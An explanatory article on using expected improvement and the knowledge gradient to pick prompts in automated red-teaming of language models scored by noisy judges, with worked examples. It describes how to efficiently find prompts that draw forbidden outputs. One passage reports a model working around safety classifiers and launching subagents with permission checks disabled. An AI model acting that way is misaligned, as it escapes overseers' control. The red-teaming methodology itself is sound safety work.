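# Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient for red-teaming with noisy judges

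## What is the search problem when a judge scores a model's answers?

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. For a language model, that means looking for prompts that draw out answers the developer's rules forbid, such as a false claim to have finished a task or instructions for a crime. In automated red-teaming, software picks or writes the prompts, and a judge (a classifier or another language model) scores each answer. Large laboratories do this routinely. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports new rounds of automated red-teaming with the company's latest internal attacker models.

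Nobody can try every prompt, so red-teamers need a way to choose which one to test next. *Expected improvement* and the *knowledge gradient* are two formulas for doing this. Both come from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the best of many options when each test is expensive. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces its use in engineering design back to the 1960s. Chemists have since used it to choose laboratory experiments, and machine-learning researchers have used it to tune neural networks. In those fields, a test usually returns a noisy measurement of what the experimenter cares about. A red-teaming test returns a fallible verdict on a single answer, and most prompts almost never cause a failure, so it isn't obvious that the two formulas work for red-teaming.

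### The parts of the search

The search starts from a *prompt pool*, a finite set of candidate prompts. It sends one prompt at a time to the *target model*, the language model under test, and the judge scores the answer. A fixed budget limits the number of tries. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this setup for chatbots in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Their pools held between 63,000 and a million utterances, their judge was a classifier that scored offensiveness from −1 to 1, and one of their experiments allowed 20,000 queries. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies the same choice of what to try next for a fixed library of attacks.

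A *failure* is an answer that breaks the stated rule, regardless of how the judge scores it. Each prompt x has a *failure probability* p(x), the chance that it produces a failure on one try. If p(x) is 0.02, a single try will most likely produce no failure, and fifty tries will produce one on average.

The search never observes p(x). It observes the judge, and the judge can go wrong in two ways. Its *sensitivity* s(x) is the chance that it flags a true failure on prompt x, and its *false-positive rate* a(x) is the chance that it flags an acceptable answer. Together they fix how often a prompt gets flagged:

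P(flag on x) = s(x) p(x) + a(x) (1 − p(x))

Repeated tries reveal the left-hand side, but testers care about p(x), which is on the right-hand side with two other unknowns, the judge's error rates. Both error rates depend on x because a judge can be good on one kind of prompt and poor on another. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives the example of judges that match text patterns. Such a judge misses an attack that succeeds in a way the pattern's author didn't foresee, and it can record a success when the target refuses in unfamiliar words.

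Many current judges are language models that grade answers. In *Value Probes* (2026), the judge reasons briefly and ends with a whole number from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. If the software cannot parse the judge's reply, it records a score of 0, the same score a clean answer would get. Conventions like this contribute to the judge's error rate.

### Why tries are scarce

Each try takes time and money. Without those limits, a red team could run the whole pool a thousand times and would not need formulas for choosing what to try next. In *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind framework for testing generative models, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that one output can take seconds to produce, and that a full evaluation across several models and datasets can cost thousands of dollars and take days of computing.

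Long agent runs cost even more. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model probes the target in simulated scenarios, and a separate judge scores the target's behavior on about 30 dimensions. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, the company runs 2,300 of these sessions per model, from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Even that many sessions can miss rare behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model working around safety classifiers, or launching subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a behavior turned up once in 10,000 sessions, 2,300 sessions would miss it about 79% of the time. The audit's scenarios are designed to provoke bad behavior, so it should be more likely to find such behavior, but nobody knows in advance how much more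 likely.

Someone then has to read the results, and human attention may well run out before the computing budget does. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it infeasible to review every transcript manually when it looked for cheating in its own evaluations, so it turned to language-model reviewers. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a red-teaming agent that found 7 of 10 behaviors Anthropic's researchers had implanted. The agent produced many potentially concerning transcripts, which a human must review.

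### Predicting the prompts nobody has tried

With 20,000 tries and a million prompts, 98% of the pool goes untested. The search therefore needs a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried prompts from those of tried ones. The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. It describes each prompt's score with a normal distribution, which has a mean (the best guess at the score) and a standard deviation (how far off that guess might be). It also treats the scores of similar prompts as correlated, so a high score on one prompt raises the guesses for prompts like it.

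Frazier and Wang (2015), in *Bayesian optimization for materials design*, derive the update from the standard rule for conditioning one normal variable on others. Let X be the n prompts tried so far and y their scores. Let μ₀(x) be the guess before any data and k(x, x′) the *kernel*, a function that gives the covariance between the scores of two prompts. K is the table of kernel values among the tried prompts, λ² is the variance of the noise in a score, and I is the identity matrix. After n tries, the *posterior* mean and variance for any prompt x are:

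μₙ(x) = μ₀(x) + k(x, X) [K + λ²I]⁻¹ (y − μ₀(X))

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + λ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first line adds a correction to the old guess. The correction combines the differences between the observed and expected scores, weighting each by how closely its prompt resembles x and discounting for noise. The second line starts with the old variance at x and subtracts the uncertainty that the tests have removed. The scores y do not appear in the second line, so with the kernel and noise level held fixed, a test shrinks the uncertainty by the same amount whatever its score.

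Numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, every prompt starts with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. One prompt then scores 0.60. The tried prompt's own weight is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, so its mean rises by 0.8 × 0.50, to 0.50. Other prompts move less:

| Prompt | Prior correlation with the tried prompt | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
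|---|---|---|---|
| The tried prompt | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| A close rewording | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| A nearly unrelated prompt | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Where do the correlations come from? A kernel needs numbers, and prompts are text. The common fix is a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that a pre-trained language model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard kernel then turns distance into covariance:

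k(x, x′) = α exp(−Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the embedding, α is the prior variance, and βᵢ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance along coordinate i. Lee and colleagues used sentence embeddings as x.

The method assumes that prompts with similar meanings fail at similar rates, and the evidence for that is mixed. Huang and colleagues tested Gaussian processes on nine benchmarks, using 1% of each to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error. With raw text embeddings and actively chosen questions, the estimates were worse than random sampling on seven of the nine. When the correlations came from other models' scores on the same questions, the estimates beat random sampling on all nine. This result does not transfer directly to searching for failures, because the task was to estimate an average, but it suggests that a prompt's meaning can be a poor predictor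 of whether a model fails on it.

The search is hard partly because text embeddings can have thousands of dimensions, while Frazier puts most successful applications of Bayesian optimization at 20 or fewer. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, warn that a surrogate fitted to very few observations in that many dimensions is almost uninformative. They search over system prompts with 30 evaluations in total, using a language model to propose a handful of meaningful features and rate each prompt on them.

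### The loop

Two more terms complete the machinery. An *acquisition function* is a formula that takes the surrogate's means and standard deviations and rates how useful it would be to try each prompt next. The *incumbent* is the best prompt found so far, or its score. The search then runs as follows, adapted from Frazier's outline:

1. Try a small random sample of prompts from the pool and record the judge's scores.
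2. Fit the surrogate to every score so far, which gives each prompt in the pool a posterior mean and standard deviation.
3. Compute the acquisition function for each candidate and pick the prompt with the highest value.
4. Send that prompt to the target model, have the judge score the answer, and add the result to the record.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Return either the prompt with the best observed score or the prompt with the highest posterior mean.

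Without noise, the posterior mean at a tried prompt equals its score, so the choice in step 6 hardly matters for prompts the search has tried. Noise makes the two values differ. In the example above, the tried prompt has an observed score of 0.60 and a posterior mean of 0.50, and either number could serve as the incumbent. The choice matters because the best observed score in a long run is likely to be high partly by chance.

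Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient both slot into step 3. Everything else in the loop can stay the same.

### Two sources of randomness

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, because language models usually pick each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful requests on four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew answers with different labels (refusal, partial compliance, compliance) in different runs. Even at temperature zero, which should make a model pick the most likely next word every time, about 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, so the exact rates may not transfer. But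 for larger models too, p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so one safe answer does not show that a prompt is safe.

Some of Larsen's flips came from the judge alone, including at least 9 of the 81 flips for one model at temperature zero. Other work isolates this effect by rerunning a judge on answers it has already scored. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% for two OpenAI models serving as judges at temperature 1, falling to 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7% across four judges at temperature zero. Those judges mostly chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from detecting a broken rule.

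Noise in the judge's scores and variation in the target's answers need different remedies. During its search, *Value Probes* takes the median of three judge samples. This makes the score of a single answer more stable, but only sampling a new answer can test how the target would respond on another try.

Neither remedy corrects a *persistent judge error*, a mistake the judge repeats whenever it sees the same kind of answer. For example, a judge that flags every answer naming a poison will flag one that tells a worried parent whom to call, even if it scores that answer a hundred times.

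The Gaussian process formulas above assume that the noise in each score is independent and has the same variance everywhere. Frazier and Wang caution that real experiments often violate both assumptions. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is far from constant. If the flag probability is q, the variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is one half and about 0.01 when q is 1%. Persistent errors are a bigger problem because similar answers share them. The surrogate can't distinguish a cluster of shared mistakes from a cluster of bad prompts, and more data reduces its estimated uncertainty about the mistaken scores.

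### Finding the worst prompt, finding many, or estimating a rate

Whether a search is good depends on what the red team is trying to learn. For example, a toy pool might contain four prompts. The model fails on prompt A 60% of the time, and A makes up 0.1% of real use. Prompt B is a rewording of A with the same share of use, and the model fails on it 55% of the time. Prompt C concerns a different subject and makes up 0.8% of use, with a failure rate of 20%. Prompt D represents everyday traffic, the remaining 99% of use, and the model fails on it once in a thousand tries.

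A team looking for the worst prompt wants the x with the highest p(x), and should spend its tries finding out whether A or B has the higher value. A team looking for many different failures, so that developers can fix each one, should skip B once it has found A and search for C instead. Lee and colleagues had this second aim, and penalized test cases that resembled failures they had already found. A team estimating how often failures occur needs the average of p(x), weighted by how often each prompt is used. Here that average is 0.37%. C contributes the largest share of it, about 43%, while the worst prompt in the pool contributes 16%.

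Engineers who test vehicles and other software-controlled machines make similar distinctions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates the goals of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) favors estimating the probability, on the grounds that doing this well also achieves the other two goals. That argument is appealing when the tester knows how often each input occurs, as with weather or traffic around an aircraft. It is weaker for a public chatbot, because the mix of prompts shifts and some users are deliberately looking for A.

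*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A striking failure also doesn't establish how much risk there is in deployment. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one.

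In their standard forms, expected improvement and the knowledge gradient both value a try by how much it raises the best result so far, so they are tools for finding A.

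## How does expected improvement choose the next prompt?

Expected improvement (EI) is the older and more widely used of the two formulas. Frazier credits Močkus with proposing it in 1975, and Jones, Schonlau and Welch with making it popular. Their 1998 paper built an algorithm called Efficient Global Optimization around it. Many software packages for Bayesian optimization still use EI by default.

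### One try left

The formula comes from a thought experiment in which a red team has one try left before it must submit a single prompt as the worst it has found. It can submit only a prompt it has tried, and a try reveals a prompt's true value exactly. The true value v(x) is the average score that prompt x would earn over infinitely many tries, which equals the failure probability p(x) if the judge makes no mistakes.

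If the team stopped now, it would hand in the incumbent, whose value the formulas below call "best". If it tries x first, it will hand in whichever of the two prompts has the higher value. So the last try gains v(x) − best when x beats the incumbent, and nothing otherwise. A disappointing prompt does no harm, because the team still has the incumbent. The team doesn't know v(x) in advance, so it averages the gain over the surrogate's distribution for v(x):

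EI(x) = E[max(v(x) − best, 0)]

That distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This means that v(x) = μ + σu, where u is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Prompt x beats the incumbent when u is greater than −z, with z = (μ − best)/σ. The average gain is an integral over those winning values of u:

EI(x) = ∫ (μ − best + σu) φ(u) du, from u = −z to ∞

= (μ − best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

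= σ f(z), where f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z.

The number z is how many standard deviations the prompt's mean lies above the incumbent, and it is negative for most prompts. Φ(z) is the chance that the prompt beats the incumbent. The function f(z) is the expected gain in units of σ. It falls quickly as z decreases, from 0.40 at z = 0 to 0.083 at −1, 0.0085 at −2 and 0.0004 at −3. Multiplying f(z) by σ gives the expected gain in score points.

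A prompt's EI rises with its mean and its standard deviation. For small changes the rates are Φ(z) and φ(z) respectively, so adding 0.01 to the mean adds about 0.01 × Φ(z) to EI. *Exploitation* means trying a prompt because its mean is high, and *exploration* means trying one because its value is uncertain. EI balances the two with no extra setting to tune.

### Three prompts

This example uses three prompts, A, B and C, unrelated to the toy pool above. The team has tried A, the incumbent, but not B or C.

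| Prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | z | Chance of beating 0.50 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incumbent) | 0.50 | 0.05 | | | |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 31% | 0.040 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 46% | 0.035 |

For B, f(−0.5) = −0.5 × 0.309 + 0.352 = 0.198, and multiplying by 0.20 gives 0.040. For C, f(−0.1) = −0.1 × 0.460 + 0.397 = 0.351, and multiplying by 0.10 gives 0.035. The search tries B.

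B has the higher EI even though C has the higher mean and is more likely to beat A. When B does beat A, its average margin is 0.13, against 0.08 for C, and EI counts any result below A as zero improvement. The choice is close, and if C's standard deviation were 0.12 instead of 0.10, its EI would be 0.043 and the search would try C. A small error in the surrogate's uncertainty can therefore change the choice, and for prompts that uncertainty depends on text embeddings, which may predict failures poorly.

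### What noise breaks

The thought experiment assumed exact observations, which a red team doesn't get. If prompt A's score were exact, its standard deviation would be zero. The table instead gives 0.05, which is about what it would be after four tries with the prior and noise level of the earlier Gaussian process example.

If "best" is the highest score on record, noise can inflate it a lot. Suppose A's true value is 0.50 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of A's four scores will average 0.60. If a search tried 100 prompts with the same true value as A, once each, the top score would average 0.75.

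An inflated incumbent favors very uncertain prompts, because only they have much chance of beating it. With 0.60 as "best", EI falls to 0.017 for B and 0.007 for C, so B's narrow lead becomes a wide one. In the variant where C has a standard deviation of 0.12, the lucky score makes the search try B when it should try C.

Judges that answer only yes or no make this much worse. The first flag sets the highest recorded score to 1, and no prompt's true value can exceed 1. The formula still gives every prompt a positive EI because a normal distribution has no upper limit, but the ranking now depends on the probabilities of impossible values above 1.

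A second problem is that the team sees only the judge's noisy score, not a prompt's true value. If it tries B and the judge scores the answer 0.65, B may or may not be better than A. EI was derived on the assumption that the team would switch to B exactly when B was better. In practice the team will sometimes switch to a worse prompt and sometimes miss a better one, so EI includes gains that the team can't reliably collect.

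The formula also has no term for the noise in the next score. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, one score moves B's mean 80% of the way from 0.40 to that score. If the standard deviation is 0.50, the largest possible for a yes-or-no verdict, one score moves the mean only 14% of the way. The team learns far less from the noisier score, but B's EI is 0.040 in both cases.

Practitioners have patched the formula to account for noise. One patch that Frazier lists replaces the distribution of the true value with the distribution of the next observed score, but this makes EI increase with noise. With noise of 0.50, B's EI rises from 0.040 to 0.17, so the search would wrongly favor prompts because their scores are unreliable. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a later tutorial, reports that EI performs well in practice, especially without noise, but that more sophisticated acquisition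 functions are known to beat it when evaluations are noisy.

### A steadier incumbent

The simplest repair replaces the highest observed score with the highest posterior mean. The posterior mean discounts lucky scores, so in the example "best" goes back to 0.50. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three incumbents: the highest observed score, the highest posterior mean among the options already tried, and the highest posterior mean anywhere in the search space. The paper examines whether the average *regret* per try shrinks to zero in a long search, where regret is the gap between the best possible value and the value of the option tried.

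They proved that it does for both posterior-mean incumbents, assuming that the true values follow the Gaussian process and that the noise is normal with constant variance. They could not prove it for the highest observed score, and they explain why it may be false. If one lucky score exceeds the true value of every option, the highest observed score stays too high for the rest of the search. As data accumulate and uncertainty shrinks, z becomes more and more negative everywhere, and expected improvement then depends much more on a prompt's standard deviation than on its mean. The search drifts toward pure exploration and stops using what it has learned about which options are good.

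Their experiments fit that account. They ran each version 100 times on six standard test functions with two to six dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, allowing 500 tries after an initial sample. With noise of 0.001, the three incumbents performed about equally well. As the noise increased to 0.1, the highest observed score did noticeably worse than the other two, especially on the harder functions. On one four-dimensional function, the highest observed score on average passed the true optimum within the 40 initial tries. Yes-or-no verdicts can be noisier than the scores in any of these tests.

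The proofs offer less help with a realistic budget. For the kernel described earlier, and with the highest posterior mean anywhere as incumbent, Wang and colleagues show that total regret over T tries grows no faster than a constant times

T^(3/4) × (log T)^((d+2)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions and 20,000 tries, the logarithmic factor alone is about 90 billion, and text embeddings can have far more dimensions. The theorem rules out getting stuck forever, but it promises nothing about the first 20,000 tries.

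A paper from earlier the same year by an overlapping team, *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does prove a convergence rate for the highest observed score. It measures error as the gap between the best possible value and the highest observed score, so a single lucky score can close the gap. A red team could meet this guarantee while holding a mediocre prompt that once scored well.

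For practical use, Wang and colleagues recommend the highest posterior mean among tried options, because searching a continuous space for the highest mean anywhere takes extra computation. That matters much less with a finite prompt pool, since the search computes every prompt's mean anyway. Considering only tried prompts still makes sense because it matches the thought experiment, in which the team may not hand in a prompt it hasn't tested.

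Even with a better incumbent, expected improvement can trap a search. With "best" at 0.50, the formula gives A an EI of 0.020, half of B's, as though A could beat its own value. Suppose that, after many more tries, A and C both have standard deviations of 0.005 and their means are still 0.50 and 0.49. A's EI is then 0.0020 and C's is 0.00004. The search keeps retrying A, whose standard deviation falls only with the square root of the number of tries. A would need roughly 2,200 times as many tries before the search tried C again, and C might still be the worse prompt.

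Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) saw related behavior in their tests at Facebook, described in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*. With a posterior-mean incumbent, EI often proposed clusters of similar candidates and explored too little. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (2017) studies a finite set of options with noisy measurements, as in a prompt pool, and proves that EI is far from optimal at identifying the best one.

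### Versions of the formula built for noise

Huang, Allen and colleagues proposed *augmented EI* in 2006. It makes two changes. To choose the incumbent, it ranks tried prompts by a cautious estimate, such as the mean minus one standard deviation, and then uses the winner's posterior mean as "best". A prompt with one lucky score and a lot of remaining uncertainty is therefore unlikely to become the incumbent. It then multiplies EI by a discount:

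1 − λ / √(σ² + λ²)

Here λ is the standard deviation of the noise in the next score. Without noise, the discount factor is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary expected improvement. If the noise is large compared with the remaining uncertainty about the prompt, the factor is close to zero, because the team would learn little from another score. In the example, with λ = 0.10, the factor is 0.55 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.11 for A. In Picheny and Ginsbourger's code for the statistical language R, the user supplies the noise level.

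The discount is a rule of thumb. Letham and colleagues object that it doesn't follow from any stated goal of the search and is justified mainly by the fact that it works. It does seem to work. *A benchmark of kriging-based infill criteria for noisy optimization* compared ten acquisition functions (kriging is another name for Gaussian process regression), and according to Letham and colleagues, augmented EI and the knowledge gradient generally did best. The benchmark's noise was normal with constant variance, as the methods assume, so it doesn't show how well they would work with yes-or-no verdicts.

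Letham's team went back to the thought experiment instead. Their *noisy EI* deals directly with the fact that nobody knows the true values of the prompts already tried. It works as follows:

1. Draw one plausible set of true values for all the tried prompts from the surrogate's posterior distribution.
2. Pretend those values are exact observations and refit the surrogate to them.
3. Compute ordinary EI for each candidate, using the highest value in that set as "best".
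4. Repeat with many other sets and average the results.

In some draws A's true value is 0.45 and easy to beat, and in others it is 0.55. If beliefs about the three prompts are independent, the average improvement is 0.042 for B and 0.040 for C. Accounting for the uncertainty about A raises C's average more than B's, because that uncertainty matters more to a prompt whose mean is close to A's.

Letham and colleagues tested noisy EI on four artificial problems with two to six parameters, giving each method 50 tries and repeating each run 100 times. Noisy EI beat or matched every rival. The most informative comparison was with a version of EI that used a posterior-mean incumbent. The two methods are identical without noise, so the whole difference in their results came from how they handled it. The team also used noisy EI on live systems. In one case, a space-filling design picked 30 configurations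 of Facebook's server software, noisy EI chose the next 70, and engineers adopted the results.

Noisy EI is always zero for a prompt that has already been tried, so the search never sends the same prompt twice. In Letham's applications, testing the neighbors of a promising setting could provide more information about it. With prompts, this works only if similar wordings fail at similar rates. Noisy EI also averages over the noise in past scores but has no term for the noise in the next one.

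A version that Scott and colleagues published in 2011 does account for the next score's noise. It keeps the rule that the team may only hand in a tried prompt, and asks how much the highest posterior mean among tried prompts will rise, on average, after one more noisy score:

E[highest mean among tried prompts after trying x] − highest mean among tried prompts now

A noisier score moves the means less, so it is worth less. Scoring a prompt again can also have value, because another score for A may show that a different tried prompt is the better one to hand in. If observations are exact, the expression reduces to ordinary EI. Scott's team presented the expression as an approximation to the knowledge gradient, which drops the restriction to tried prompts. Frazier argues that the expression is the most natural way to extend EI to noisy measurements. The argument is persuasive because the extension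 changes only the assumption that is false.

The table shows the values for the three prompts. It omits Scott's version, which gives B and C the same values as the knowledge gradient in this example.

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EI, "best" = 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Ordinary EI, "best" = 0.60 | 0.0004 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Augmented EI, noise 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
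| Augmented EI, noise 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.0007 |
| Noisy EI | 0 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

B wins in every row, though its lead ranges from about 5% to more than fourfold.

All these versions are easiest to use when the noise is the same for every prompt, but for yes-or-no verdicts it varies from prompt to prompt. In *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of tries even when the noise level differs between options. In their experiments, the corrected formula could outperform ordinary EI on test functions and on a neural network compression task.

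### When every value rounds to zero

EI can also fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. For example, a prompt might have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which would be ordinary in a pool where failures are rare. Against an incumbent of 0.50, z is −49 and the true EI is about 10⁻⁵²⁷. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer records zero. A prompt with a mean of 0.02 and the same standard deviation has a much higher EI, but that EI also rounds to zero, so the search can't rank the second prompt above the first.

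Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, found this defect in every existing implementation they knew of. Their remedy, *LogEI*, computes the logarithm of EI directly:

log EI(x) = log σ + log f(z)

Taking the logarithm after computing f(z) would be too late, since f(z) has already become zero. LogEI instead uses a different expression for each range of z. When z is above −1, it computes log f(z) in the obvious way. For lower values it uses an algebraically equivalent form that avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. For extremely low values it uses an approximation:

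log f(z) ≈ −z²/2 − log(2π)/2 − 2 log |z|

The two prompts above get values of about −1,214 and −1,165, which a computer can easily compare.

In a continuous search space, software usually looks for the highest EI by starting at random points and climbing uphill. Where EI and its slope are both zero, the software has no uphill direction to follow, and the search becomes random guessing. On a simple ten-dimensional bowl-shaped function, EI stalled after about 75 observations, while LogEI kept improving. Ament and colleagues show that the problem grows as the search nears the optimum and its uncertainty shrinks, and that it is worst when high values occupy a small part of the space. High values are similarly rare in a pool with few failures. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds that flat regions multiply as the number of dimensions rises, and *Beyond Objective-Based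 Improvement* (2026) connects EI's near-zero regions with searches that explore too little.

LogEI does not always improve on EI. Ament and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on a 100-dimensional route-planning task and a 103-dimensional model-tuning task. Maximizing EI more accurately also helps less when the surrogate's predictions are poor. Ament and colleagues still recommend replacing EI with LogEI everywhere because the change adds little computation. Others have followed this advice, including *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026), a drug-design system that uses logarithmic versions throughout.

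A search over a fixed prompt pool needs LogEI less often, because it can compute EI for every prompt instead of having to follow its gradient. If B has an EI of 0.040, it doesn't matter that EI rounds to zero for half a million other prompts. But EI can round to zero for the whole pool, for example after a lucky flag has set "best" to 1, and the search then breaks the tie arbitrarily. LogEI ranks the prompts as EI would with exact arithmetic, so the inflated "best" still distorts the ranking.

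## How does the knowledge gradient choose the next prompt?

Expected improvement counts gains that a team can't reliably get when its scores are noisy. The *knowledge gradient* (KG) counts only how much the next noisy score is expected to improve the team's final choice. KG changes two rules of the thought experiment behind expected improvement. The last try returns a noisy score instead of the true value, and the team can then submit any prompt in the pool, including one it has never tried.

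A team that stopped now would hand in the prompt with the highest posterior mean, and that mean is its best guess at what the prompt is worth. One more score shifts the means, and the team hands in whichever prompt then comes out on top. KG is the expected rise:

KG(x) = E[highest mean in the pool after trying x] − highest mean in the pool now

The result can't be negative, because the team can always keep its present choice, and on average a new score leaves that prompt's mean unchanged. All the value of a try comes from the chance that the team will switch.

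Shanti Gupta and Klaus Miescke proposed the rule in 1996 for *ranking and selection*, in which an experimenter takes noisy measurements of a finite list of options and then picks one. Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik named it the knowledge gradient in 2008 and analyzed it for options whose values are unrelated. In 2009 they extended it to correlated options, such as the prompts in a pool.

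### The formula for unrelated prompts

Suppose the surrogate treats the prompts as unrelated, so that a score for x changes only the mean for x. The next score for x will differ from the current mean μ because the true value is uncertain, with standard deviation σ, and because the score is noisy, with standard deviation λ. The score's variance around μ is therefore σ² + λ².

The surrogate then moves the mean by a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ²) of the distance between μ and the score. Multiplying that fraction by the score's standard deviation shows how far the mean is likely to move. Before the team sees the score, the new mean is μ + σ̃u, where u is a standard normal variable and

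σ̃² = σ⁴ / (σ² + λ²)

Without noise, σ̃ equals σ, because one score reveals the true value of x. As the noise grows, σ̃ shrinks toward zero, because the score gives less information about x. Trying x reduces the variance of the team's belief about it by σ̃².

Let m be the highest mean among all the other prompts. If x trails m, the team switches to x only when the new mean exceeds m, and it then gains μ + σ̃u − m. Averaging this gain gives the same integral as in the derivation of expected improvement, with σ̃ in place of σ and m in place of "best". If x is the current leader, the team switches away from x when its new mean falls below m, and it gains m − (μ + σ̃u) by doing so. The bell curve is symmetric, so both cases lead to one formula:

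KG(x) = σ̃ f(ζ), with ζ = −|μ − m| / σ̃

Here f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z), as before. The software needs only the two highest means in the pool and one evaluation of f per prompt, so scoring even a million prompts takes little time.

### The three prompts again

In the earlier example, the team had tried prompt A but not B or C. The table gives KG for two noise levels and EI computed against an incumbent of 0.50.

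| Prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | EI | KG, noise 0.1 | KG, noise 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incumbent) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.0015 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.0027 |

With noise of 0.1, B has a σ̃ of 0.179 and a ζ of −0.56, so f(ζ) is 0.180 and KG is 0.032. With noise of 0.6, B's σ̃ drops to 0.063 and its ζ to −1.58, and its KG falls to 0.0015. C's KG also falls, but less steeply, so KG now picks C. EI is the same at both noise levels, so it still picks B.

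The switch happens because B is further behind A than C is. With noise of 0.1, any score above 0.525 puts B ahead of A, and the surrogate gives that a 29% chance. With noise of 0.6, one score moves B's mean only 10% of the way to that score instead of 80%, so B would need a score above 1.40. C, which trails A by only 0.01, needs a score above 0.51 at the lower noise level (a 44% chance) and above 0.86 at the higher one (a 27% chance).

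On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 1.40 is impossible, yet the surrogate gives B a 6% chance of reaching it. Noise of 0.6 is impossible on that scale too. But the choice already switches at about 0.43, and a yes-or-no verdict on a prompt that the judge flags half the time is noisier than that. (For yes-or-no verdicts the normal formula is only an approximation.)

Augmented EI, which discounts EI for noise, still ranks B above C. With noise of 0.6, it gives B about 0.0020 and C about 0.0005. The discount depends on how uncertain a prompt is, not on how close the prompt is to the lead, so it lowers C's score more because C is better known.

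If only one try remains, the choice matters little, because at that noise level a try on either prompt is worth at most 0.003. With more tries left, KG can choose the wrong prompt. Averaging ten scores reduces the noise from 0.6 to 0.19. A team that commits ten tries to one prompt can expect to gain 0.021 from B and 0.014 from C, so B is better for ten tries even though C is better for one. Ten tries on B are worth almost fourteen times as much as one. As the number of tries grows, the value of testing B rises slowly at first, then faster, and later levels off. KG looks only one try ahead, so it accounts only for the slow start. *The Knowledge Gradient* lists a literature on this "S-curve effect".

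### When the two formulas agree

Frazier and Wang show that KG is identical to EI if scores are exact and the team may submit only prompts it has tried. The second condition often makes no difference. When scores are exact and prompts are unrelated, KG and EI agree on every untried prompt as long as a tried prompt has the highest mean in the pool.

EI and KG differ when an untried prompt has the highest mean. Suppose the pool also held an untried prompt with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and scores were exact. Its EI against A's 0.50 would be 0.070, and its KG would be 0.020. The difference of 0.05 is what the team could gain by handing in the new prompt without testing it, which EI includes in the value of the test and KG does not.

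Frazier says the freedom to hand in an untried prompt suits a decision-maker who tolerates some risk. A red team is unlikely to hand in a prompt it has never seen fail, so Scott's version, which allows only tried prompts, suits it better. The two versions can assign different values to repeating a prompt. At the lower noise level, KG gives repeating A a value of 0.005, because a poor score could lead the team to hand in C instead. Scott's version gives it a value of zero, because the team has tried no other prompt it could switch to.

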